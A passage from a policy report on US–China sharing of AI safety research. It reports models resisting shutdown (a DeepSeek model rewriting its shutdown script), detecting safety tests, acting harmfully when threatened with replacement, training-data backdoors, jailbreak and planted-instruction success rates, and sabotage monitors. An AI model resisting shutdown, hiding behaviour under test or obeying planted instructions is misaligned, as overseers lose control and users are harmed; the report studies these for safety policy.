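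Joint testing is riskier than sharing a set of questions, since the partner may get access to the model itself. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) describe evaluations that could reduce this risk by hiding the model's weights from the tester and the exact tests from the developer. They think this is technically possible, but somebody still has to build systems that do it efficiently.

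### Should rivals avoid technical subjects?

RAND is more cautious and prefers nontechnical subjects. Many of those it suggests, such as incident reporting, are protocols in Bucknall and colleagues' sense. RAND also suggests discussing "red lines" that mark when a model's abilities or behavior call for greater concern, and exchanging lessons about running a government safety institute.

The advice is based partly on which country would gain. RAND thought in January 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety, so a technical exchange would mostly benefit China. Americans could learn more from China's experience with regulation. RAND admits that even nontechnical help could lead China to use AI more widely, but such help would at least avoid leaking the most sensitive technical details.

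Verification research is technical, but Bucknall and colleagues give it low risk ratings, and RAND doesn't discuss it. A rule against sharing any technical research would block it, which seems too strict. RAND mainly fears that safety techniques will make Chinese AI more capable, and a method for measuring how much computing power a data center uses would hardly do that.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disagrees with RAND more directly. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how they test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan accepts that the line between testing for an ability and building it can be fine. As a rule of thumb, if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and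 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even adversaries to use it.

The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. The rule also works badly if the small gain in capability is the one a rival needs to build a weapon. But it requires officials to consider what they lose by withholding a technique, which a ban on technical subjects doesn't. If technical talks prove too risky, Sheehan would fall back on discussing general approaches to testing, which is close to RAND's position. Sheehan also thinks future safety breakthroughs may come from China, in which case the United States would have more to gain from technical exchange than RAND assumed.

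### Alignment training, interpretability and safeguards

Bucknall and colleagues chose areas where cooperation was emerging or already had prominent supporters. They did not rate alignment training, interpretability or safeguards, which make up much of the field. The ratings below apply their four risks to these areas, but the judgments are this report's own, and others could reasonably disagree.

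| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Interpretability | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Safeguards | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |

Alignment training gets the worst rating on capabilities because its methods can also make a model more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The ratings are for new methods, since a rival gains nothing from a method it already uses. Teaching a model to be honest seldom requires military or scientific secrets. In a joint project, however, a partner who supplies training data could include examples that make the model misbehave whenever it sees a particular phrase.

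Sharing interpretability research carries a relatively low but not minimal capability risk, because its findings have occasionally inspired more efficient designs. A partner who studies a company's private model may need access to its weights and could steal them. Researchers can avoid this risk by studying models whose weights anyone can download.

Sharing a filter or monitor does little to improve a rival's capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point, that jointly evaluating control and supervision systems doesn't seem to carry the same risks as evaluating models directly. But engineers who build a filter against biological weapons have to specify what it should block, which can involve dangerous knowledge. Someone who knows exactly how a safeguard works may also find it easier to get around.

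Which of these areas is riskiest depends on what a government fears. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead in AI should worry most about alignment training, while one more concerned about weapons and attacks on its own systems should examine safeguards more closely. Neither table accounts for the possibility that a rival with safer AI will use it more recklessly. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment, but none of their ratings depends on this.

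### Would the safest areas to share prevent the most harm?

Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of cooperation to later research, but low-risk areas may also have low benefits. A protocol is safe to share because it contains little that a rival doesn't already know, so the rival can't learn much from it.

Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that market incentives weren't enough to make companies apply them. A shared standard that persuaded developers to use these methods might prevent more harm than a new discovery would, but only if companies, whether Chinese or American, followed it.

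*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available ranking by benefit. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated at least one of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They scored an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also scored whether spending $10 million on the area over two years would produce significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

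| Research area | Importance | People who rated its importance | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 9 | 4 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4 | 5 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 16 | 6 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 8 | 13 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 14 | 14 |
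| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 7 | 49 |
| Defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 | 4 | 51 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 | 11 | 54 |

At first sight, this ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by risk. Evaluations for weapons and cyberattacks are near the top, while two kinds of verification are in the lower half. The importance scores alone show much the same pattern. They are a better measure for sharing than the overall rank, which partly reflects how much progress new money would buy, because a finished result costs little to send.

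The evidence is thin, however. Only three people rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, and the experts disagreed strongly about hardware verification. The survey also left out governance, so it provides little evidence about protocols. Respondents rated the value of the research, not the value of giving the results to a rival. An American test for biological dangers protects people from American models even if China never sees it. But verifying an agreement between the two countries requires both to accept the method, so the survey may understate the benefits of sharing verification research.

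The *Singapore Consensus* (Casper et al.) provides more recent evidence, though it doesn't rank kinds of research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes several subjects as "areas of mutual interest", where rivals can cooperate without losing much competitive advantage. These include risk thresholds, hardware-based verification, incident reporting, standards for AI agents, and evaluations of dangerous abilities. It says that improving these evaluations may be critical within months.

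This agreement between Americans and Chinese is encouraging, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier ratings. Casper and colleagues take the idea of mutual interest partly from Bucknall and colleagues. Bucknall contributed to the new document, and Mindermann, one of its lead writers, also co-wrote the earlier paper. The contributors don't all agree on which research should come first.

Research on more realistic safety tests may combine high benefits with fairly low risk. Models have begun to detect tests and behave differently during them, which makes the results less reliable. Researchers could develop more realistic tests using harmless tasks, then share the method without any information about weapons. They would still have to be careful with techniques that bring out a model's full abilities, since a rival could use those to improve its own systems.

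Research on monitoring AI agents is another good candidate for sharing. It ranks fourth in the survey, respondents largely agreed about it, and much of it requires no knowledge of weapons. However, respondents warned that monitoring agents overlaps with ordinary surveillance, and they favored approaches that governments don't control directly. The concern about surveillance is stronger if the recipient government already watches its citizens closely.

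## Who learns from whom, American or Chinese researchers?

RAND and Sheehan disagree about how much Americans could learn from China about technical safety, a field in which RAND thinks the United States clearly leads. The United States is ahead in publication counts, but by less than RAND's argument suggests, and these counts don't measure how much each country's work gets used.

### Counting safety papers

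Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory publishes the largest count of AI safety papers by country. A paper with authors in the United States and China counts for both.

| 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 11,829 (21% of world total) | 6,772 (12%) |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per paper | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Highly cited papers | 1,643 (30% of world total) | 916 (16%) |

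About 14 percent of each country's AI safety papers are highly cited, meaning they are among the most-cited tenth of papers from their year. The most famous papers are more often American. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more highly cited safety papers than any other organization, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. But Carnegie Mellon's highly cited papers average 366 citations each, while Tsinghua's average 163.

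These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a safety paper. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the papers using a very broad definition and sometimes makes mistakes. The count also leaves out papers that appeared only in Chinese, which understates China's share, and research that companies keep private, which probably understates America's. In an earlier edition, Americans had contributed to 58 percent of the highly cited papers. The drop to 30 percent within a few years probably reflects changes in the counting as well as in the research.

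Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, counts only Chinese work on the safety of the most advanced models, a much narrower definition than the Observatory's. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 such papers a month, while the Observatory's count averages about 94 Chinese papers a month over its six years. Concordia counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be unusual, but both counts have risen quickly.

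American and Chinese researchers also write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American safety papers and has stayed ahead since, although their yearly figures stop before 2023. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. For AI as a whole, researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 papers together in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). If 2 percent of these were about safety, the same share as in all AI research, that makes roughly 900 joint safety papers.

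Citation totals can't show who learns from whom. A Chinese paper's 100 citations may all come from other Chinese papers, and the Observatory's tables don't separate citations by country of origin. How laboratories use each other's work is more informative.

### Western methods in China

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has described its training in unusual detail. It tuned its first large language model, released in 2023, with direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers had published earlier that year as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly with Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model helps to judge answers so that developers need fewer human ratings. DeepSeek used it to score answers to open-ended questions, where no program can check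 whether an answer is correct. Such scoring improves the product at least as much as it improves safety, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to copy the method.

Chinese testers use Western tests too. In 2026 DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to examine an updated version of its V4 Pro model. The resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) included Agentic Misalignment, a test that Anthropic designed. The test puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or plans to replace it, and records whether the model does something harmful in response.

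Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, used a version of the same test to check whether Chinese models can detect that they are being tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on this "evaluation awareness", according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Concordia also saw a lot of it in DeepSeek's model and warns readers to interpret those results carefully. Anthropic can learn about its own test from these findings, so publishing a test can help its inventor even when nobody deliberately shares anything in return.

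### Chinese work in the West

Western researchers use Chinese datasets and models. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested WildGuard, its filter for harmful requests and answers, partly on BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, two collections of labeled answers from Peking University. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. They found the effect in one of Alibaba's Qwen models as well as in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers outside the big companies need models whose weights they can download, and many of the best are Chinese.

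DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, has also spread widely in the West since 2024. It compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second model to estimate how well each answer will do, which reduces the computation needed. Because this is a general training method, its spread is better evidence that Western researchers adopt Chinese ideas in general than that they adopt Chinese safety research.

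Examples of Western laboratories changing their practices because of a Chinese risk report are harder to find. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. No model crossed a red line. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. This independent confirmation is useful, but it doesn't give Western developers a new method.

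Some Western institutions want to hear from Chinese evaluators. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. The European AI Office also chose Concordia as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

The safety methods that we can trace have spread mostly from West to East, and more of what comes back is data and models. Part of this difference may be an illusion, because DeepSeek publishes much more about its training than OpenAI or Anthropic does, which would make a Chinese idea in an American model harder to spot than the reverse.

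### Does access lead to use?

American developers have published safety tests for years, but few Chinese companies have adopted the practice. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

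Chinese developers' safety practices changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, as Thorbecke (2026) describes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Tencent released an 81-page account of its Hy4 model's risks, the first from a major Chinese developer to include outside evaluations. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The methods were already available, and Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure from Chinese officials, who were planning a law on AI.

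Companies with the same access also behave very differently. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the results of jailbreak tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, resisted every jailbreak, as Claude did, while Kimi K2 resisted 42 percent and one of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted 32 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the same lower tier as xAI and Meta, both American. xAI and Meta fell well behind the leaders without facing export controls, so access can't be the main thing that decides how careful a developer is.

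Research can still change what people in other countries worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits international meetings and statements with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that came second to economic growth. An exemption could have a similar slow effect, but Chinese companies are unlikely to adopt safeguards as soon as American companies share them.

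### Testing Chinese safeguards

The most direct evidence of whether Chinese developers use safety research is how well their models resist misuse. In September 2025 the US testing unit CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

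A later DeepSeek model did little better in a test by an American nonprofit. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time.

The picture was more mixed for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes several tests:

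- Testers sent 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times.
- They also gave it 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, without an obviously malicious purpose. It never refused.
- They hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the best of 31 public attacks for each situation. None of these attacks succeeded in taking control of the model. It also held out against custom-made attacks longer than other downloadable models, though not as long as closed American ones.
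- On sensitive biological questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. On average it completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so this comparison does not show whose safeguards are better.

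Concordia's test of the updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in November 2026, is the most useful for judging what safeguards add, because Concordia ran the model with and without extra guardrails. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points. The model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia found the model substantially safer than the April version, so DeepSeek seems to be improving.

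### A tester with an interest

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI answers to Lutnick, so it has a reason to make Chinese models look bad.

Politics can also affect when results come out. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls seeing CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

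In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers may use online, but tested the American models' safeguards with those companies' filters switched on. CAISI discloses this and accepts that testing Z.ai's own service might give different results. Judging by Concordia's figures for DeepSeek, filters can make a large difference. The setup is fair for assessing what criminals can do with downloaded weights, but it exaggerates the gap in safeguards for people who use the models through their developers' websites.

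Even so, bias can't explain the main finding. CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with real strengths, and groups with other interests have found similar weaknesses. A major Chinese think tank with state ties found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that Concordia's own monitoring in 2025 rated the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk. Concordia has an interest too, since DeepSeek paid for its latest assessment, but the fee didn't depend on the results and DeepSeek couldn't change them.

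It is therefore safe to believe that many Chinese models have weak safeguards, but the figures of 94 and 8 percent are not a reliable measure of the general difference between the two countries, because they come from one jailbreak and models that are now more than a year old. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that joint tests like the one of Kimi K3 are harder to dismiss as protectionism. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would go further and require the same kind of safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from.

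### Researchers who cross the border

Much of the exchange between American and Chinese researchers happens inside American laboratories. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures cover all of AI, and safety teams may differ. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

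This makes Chinese and American research less separate than the publication counts suggest, because the counts classify papers by the researchers' employers. A Tsinghua graduate who works on interpretability in San Francisco adds to the American total. These researchers also know which Chinese groups do good work, can read papers available only in Chinese, and take their skills with them if they go home.

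Restrictions on people can reduce what the United States learns as well as what China learns. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy from entering the country. It applies even to alignment researchers whose work is all public. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models briefly went further by shutting out foreign staff already working at the company.

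American AI companies also set their own limits on Chinese access. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by organizations from China or other countries where it doesn't offer its products, wherever those companies are based. These rules mainly target commercial and military users, but they can also make it harder for Chinese researchers to test American models. Some testing still happens, such as Concordia's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek. Even with a government exemption for safety research, the company bans would remain unless the companies made their own exceptions.

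### Should sharing depend on getting something back?

People who want conditions can point out that for years Chinese developers could read American safety research for free but published almost none of their own test results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that much of China's apparent progress also rests on abilities extracted from American models. To them, giving such companies even more without getting anything in return looks naive. A condition might at least produce some useful information, such as test results or warnings about new kinds of failure.

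Some Chinese experts want reciprocity too. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has called for exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluation results. One-way sharing can't achieve that, because each side has to accept the other's tests.

The argument for one-way sharing is that the United States benefits when a Chinese developer uses a safety finding, even if China shares nothing in return. The House committee itself says that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese models. Better resistance to planted instructions in GLM would protect the American companies that run it. Negotiating conditions for sharing also takes time, and a warning about a dangerous flaw becomes less useful the longer it is delayed.

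This benefit is limited because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Teaching a Chinese developer to build better refusals therefore won't stop a determined criminal. It helps ordinary users more, since they don't want to remove the safeguards.

The United States can give a finding away or ask China for something in return. Suppose the finding is worth *b* to the United States if Chinese developers use it, they use it with probability *p*, and sharing it gives up an advantage worth *c*. Giving it away is then worth *pb* − *c*. If the United States instead asks for something worth *r*, and China agrees with probability *q*, the offer is worth *q*(*pb* − *c* + *r*).

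Suppose *b* is 10, *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 1. Free sharing is then worth 2. If China accepts half of all conditional offers, asking for something in return is better than sharing freely only if what China gives is worth more than 2. But if the finding also helps China's AI enough to raise *c* to 4, free sharing loses 1, and sharing is worthwhile only if China gives enough in return.

Instead of asking for payment, an American developer could share an unpublished safeguard on condition that the Chinese developer installs it and publishes the results of an outside test. If this raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.9, the offer would be worth 4 in the first example, twice as much as free sharing, even though China still refuses half the time and gives nothing else back. The numbers are invented, but developers often don't use a safeguard just because they have access to it, and this kind of condition addresses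 that problem.

Conditions on sharing work better for access to a private model or a place in a joint testing program, because either side can withdraw these later. Nobody can attach conditions to a published paper, and bargaining over an urgent warning makes little sense if both countries would suffer from the accident. Even under a deal with conditions, an American company would need a license before sending unpublished code to Z.ai, which is on the Entity List.

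## What does China keep back?

If the United States asked for something in return for its safety findings, a Chinese laboratory could offer only what Chinese law lets it send. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Most safety research seems to fall outside the draft. Older rules on software flaws, data and secrets may restrict it more often.

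### The draft catalogue

The catalogue has two parts, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which translates the edition that the draft would amend. Nobody may export prohibited technology, while restricted technology needs a license, according to China Daily. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to make a first decision on an ordinary license application, and the exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign recipient until they approve. After the two sides sign a contract, the license itself can take another 15 working days.

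In AI, the draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data law, and of high-performance agents for national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict other large models according to thresholds that 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out for the Chinese magazine South Wind Window. The core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

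- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the same figure as in the abandoned American AI diffusion rule;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but meets the third condition, which is based on rank. Rank is an odd legal test, because a model can become free to export when other companies release better ones. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would be restricted whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

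The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), adds a commercial reason, saying other countries restrict China's research while trying to "cherry-pick" its best technology. 荣 points to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese officials ordered the parties to undo the deal.

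The draft is milder than some earlier ideas. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since June, and one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. The draft would let foreigners use even restricted models through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests to a model on its developer's servers. An American tester could therefore examine a closed Chinese model remotely, but the developer would need a license to install a copy on the tester's computers.

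The ministries took comments until November 15, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. But the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies, according to the official text from 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and whenever the ministry specifically demands registration. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

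Registration can be quick. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Neither company had confirmed this when ChinaTechNews reported it. Both are prominent companies, and a university group without a legal department might take longer. Exporters also have to decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list, so a cautious laboratory may register things it doesn't need to, or not export them at all.

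### Public technology and technology about to become public

According to Global Times, the draft excludes AI technologies that are already public through open-source release, academic papers or other means. American researchers can therefore keep downloading Chinese papers, code and model weights, and Chinese researchers can discuss them with anyone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is exempt despite its rank because its full weights are public, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is restricted because it is large and closed.

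China's exclusion covers only what is already public, while the US exclusion also covers results that researchers intend to publish and drafts they send to colleagues. Releasing restricted technology as open source for the first time would still count as an export from China, but the ministry's spokesperson promises an automatic license, issued almost as soon as the developer applies (transcript in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). Open release thus depends on officials' permission, which they could stop granting more easily than the US government could start requiring licenses for papers.

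It is less clear whether a new academic paper needs a license. The spokesperson's list of cases for automatic licenses includes open-source release but not first publication in a journal. Read literally, the list would mean that a paper disclosing restricted technology needs a license until it is published and none afterward. The ministries probably don't intend this. China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation, which hardly describes posting a paper. But a Chinese researcher who emails a draft to a coauthor in California has no specific exclusion to rely on, unlike an American who sends one to Beijing.

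Moonshot can publish Kimi K3's weights without disclosing its training methods. Those methods could remain restricted, and they are often what an alignment researcher most wants to know.

### Could the draft restrict safety research?

The ministry's explanation does not mention alignment methods, interpretability tools or evaluations. Automatic licenses would even help some joint safety work, because they would also cover both joint research that uses foreign resources and participation in international standards. Countries in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would get further help with technology sharing and rule-making.

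China could still restrict an unpublished alignment method as part of a covered model's "core technology". If Alibaba trains its largest model to be honest with a new reward formula, an official could reasonably call the formula core because it helps make the model what it is. A monitor that reads the finished model's answers is a separate program and looks safer to send. Safety research could also fall under the thresholds for agents. According to 荣, one threshold covers technology that coordinates at least 60 agents at once and meets certain standards of speed and consistency. Safety researchers who build a test environment for large teams of agents could pass that threshold unintentionally.

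Security research is more clearly affected. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. To find out whether a model can write malware, an evaluator may build a program that prompts the model, runs the code it writes and keeps the versions that work. That program generates malicious code even though its purpose is safety testing. The Chinese ministry hasn't described anything like the American exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

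Biological evaluations face the same problem in China as in the United States. The draft would prohibit exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes. If a Chinese test report contained such technology, the laboratory would have to remove it before sending the report abroad, because no license is available for prohibited technology.

### Two days to report a software flaw

Since September 2021, China's Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products have required a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product to report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must include which versions the flaw affects, how it works and how much harm it could do. The company must also repair the flaw promptly, but it has to meet the reporting deadline even if the repair isn't finished.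 Other people who find flaws are encouraged, but not required, to report them.

The provisions also limit who else can be told about a flaw. Nobody may publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless the finder and the maker agree that early publication is necessary and tell the authorities. The provisions also forbid publishing tools made to exploit a flaw. Nobody may share an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organization or individual other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that finds a flaw in OpenAI's software may therefore warn OpenAI, but not Anthropic, CAISI or an international pool of safety researchers.

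In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. The penalty was mild, but Chinese companies learned from it that they have to tell the ministry about a flaw even if they have already told the foreign maker.

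Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study, that the reports also reach China's Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage. An American who privately warns a Chinese developer about a flaw should therefore assume that Chinese intelligence may know about it within days, possibly before anyone has fixed it. If an American product has the same flaw, the American should warn its maker before warning the Chinese developer.

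It is unclear how far the provisions apply to AI models. They cover software and hardware, so a bug in the program that runs a model, or in a tool that lets an agent use other software, surely counts. Chinese security companies already treat some AI failures as vulnerabilities too. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), a publicity article about the security firm 360, lists prompt injection, in which someone plants text to take control of a model, alongside faulty access controls as a type of flaw in agent software. According to the article, the company's own agent found 13 previously unknown flaws in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and the project's maintainers confirmed 12. Regulators had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 vulnerabilities that 360's agent had found in all kinds of software.

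A jailbreak fits the provisions less well. When a prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, the software is working as designed, and the fault is in what the model learned. There may be no particular version to name or patch to wait for. A model's tendency to deceive its overseers is even further from what the drafters had in mind in 2021. Chinese developers can probably share such findings with foreigners, but after what happened to Alibaba Cloud, a company may prefer to ask the authorities first.

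### Evaluation data and secrets

A safety finding often comes with data, such as the questions in a test, the model's answers or records of what real users did. Under China's 2021 Data Security Law and the rules that implement it, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, a company doesn't have to treat data as important unless officials have told the company, or announced publicly, that it is. The same reform exempts academic cooperation data from the main export procedures if it contains no personal information or important data. A set of invented questions about hacking or honesty should therefore be fairly easy to send abroad.

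Real conversations are harder to share, because users reveal their names, illnesses and political opinions. A developer that wants to show American researchers how people misuse its chatbot could remove the personal details, or write a summary with a few invented examples. Data from a power company or a ministry is even riskier to share. A filter trained on a power company's records of real attacks might be a good safeguard, but the draft catalogue would restrict the filter too if it counted as a large model and the records were important data.

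Under national measures from 2018, if a foreign journal asks government-funded scientists for the data behind a paper, they must give that data to their own institution before publication. This doesn't necessarily stop the paper, but it gives the institution a chance to object.

Secrecy law is less predictable. China's State Secrets Law covers science and technology, and a revision in force since May 2024 also requires protection for "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could have adverse effects if it leaked. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends to documents and data that bear on national security and interests. Neither law mentions AI safety, but a state-backed laboratory that finds a dangerous weakness in a model the government uses could hardly be sure it was allowed to share the finding. A Chinese laboratory may not learn that a finding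 is secret until after sending it, whereas an American company can check an unpublished finding against a published control list.

### Researchers who stay at home

China also limits what its experts can tell foreigners in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain an executive as leverage. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip to the authorities afterward. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither restriction appears in a published rule, so outsiders can't tell how many people are affected or whether the restrictions still apply.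 Chinese law does require people with access to state secrets to get permission before going abroad.

Safety evaluators still travel, as Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October 2026 shows. The limits seem to fall hardest on the people who build the most advanced models, and they are the ones who know which alignment methods failed. An American developer could send one of them a paper but might never be able to ask why those methods failed.

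### What a laboratory could give in return

Suppose an American company offers a Chinese developer its monitor for catching sabotage in AI-written code and asks for something in return. The table shows how Chinese law, if the draft catalogue took effect as written, would probably treat several things the developer might offer.

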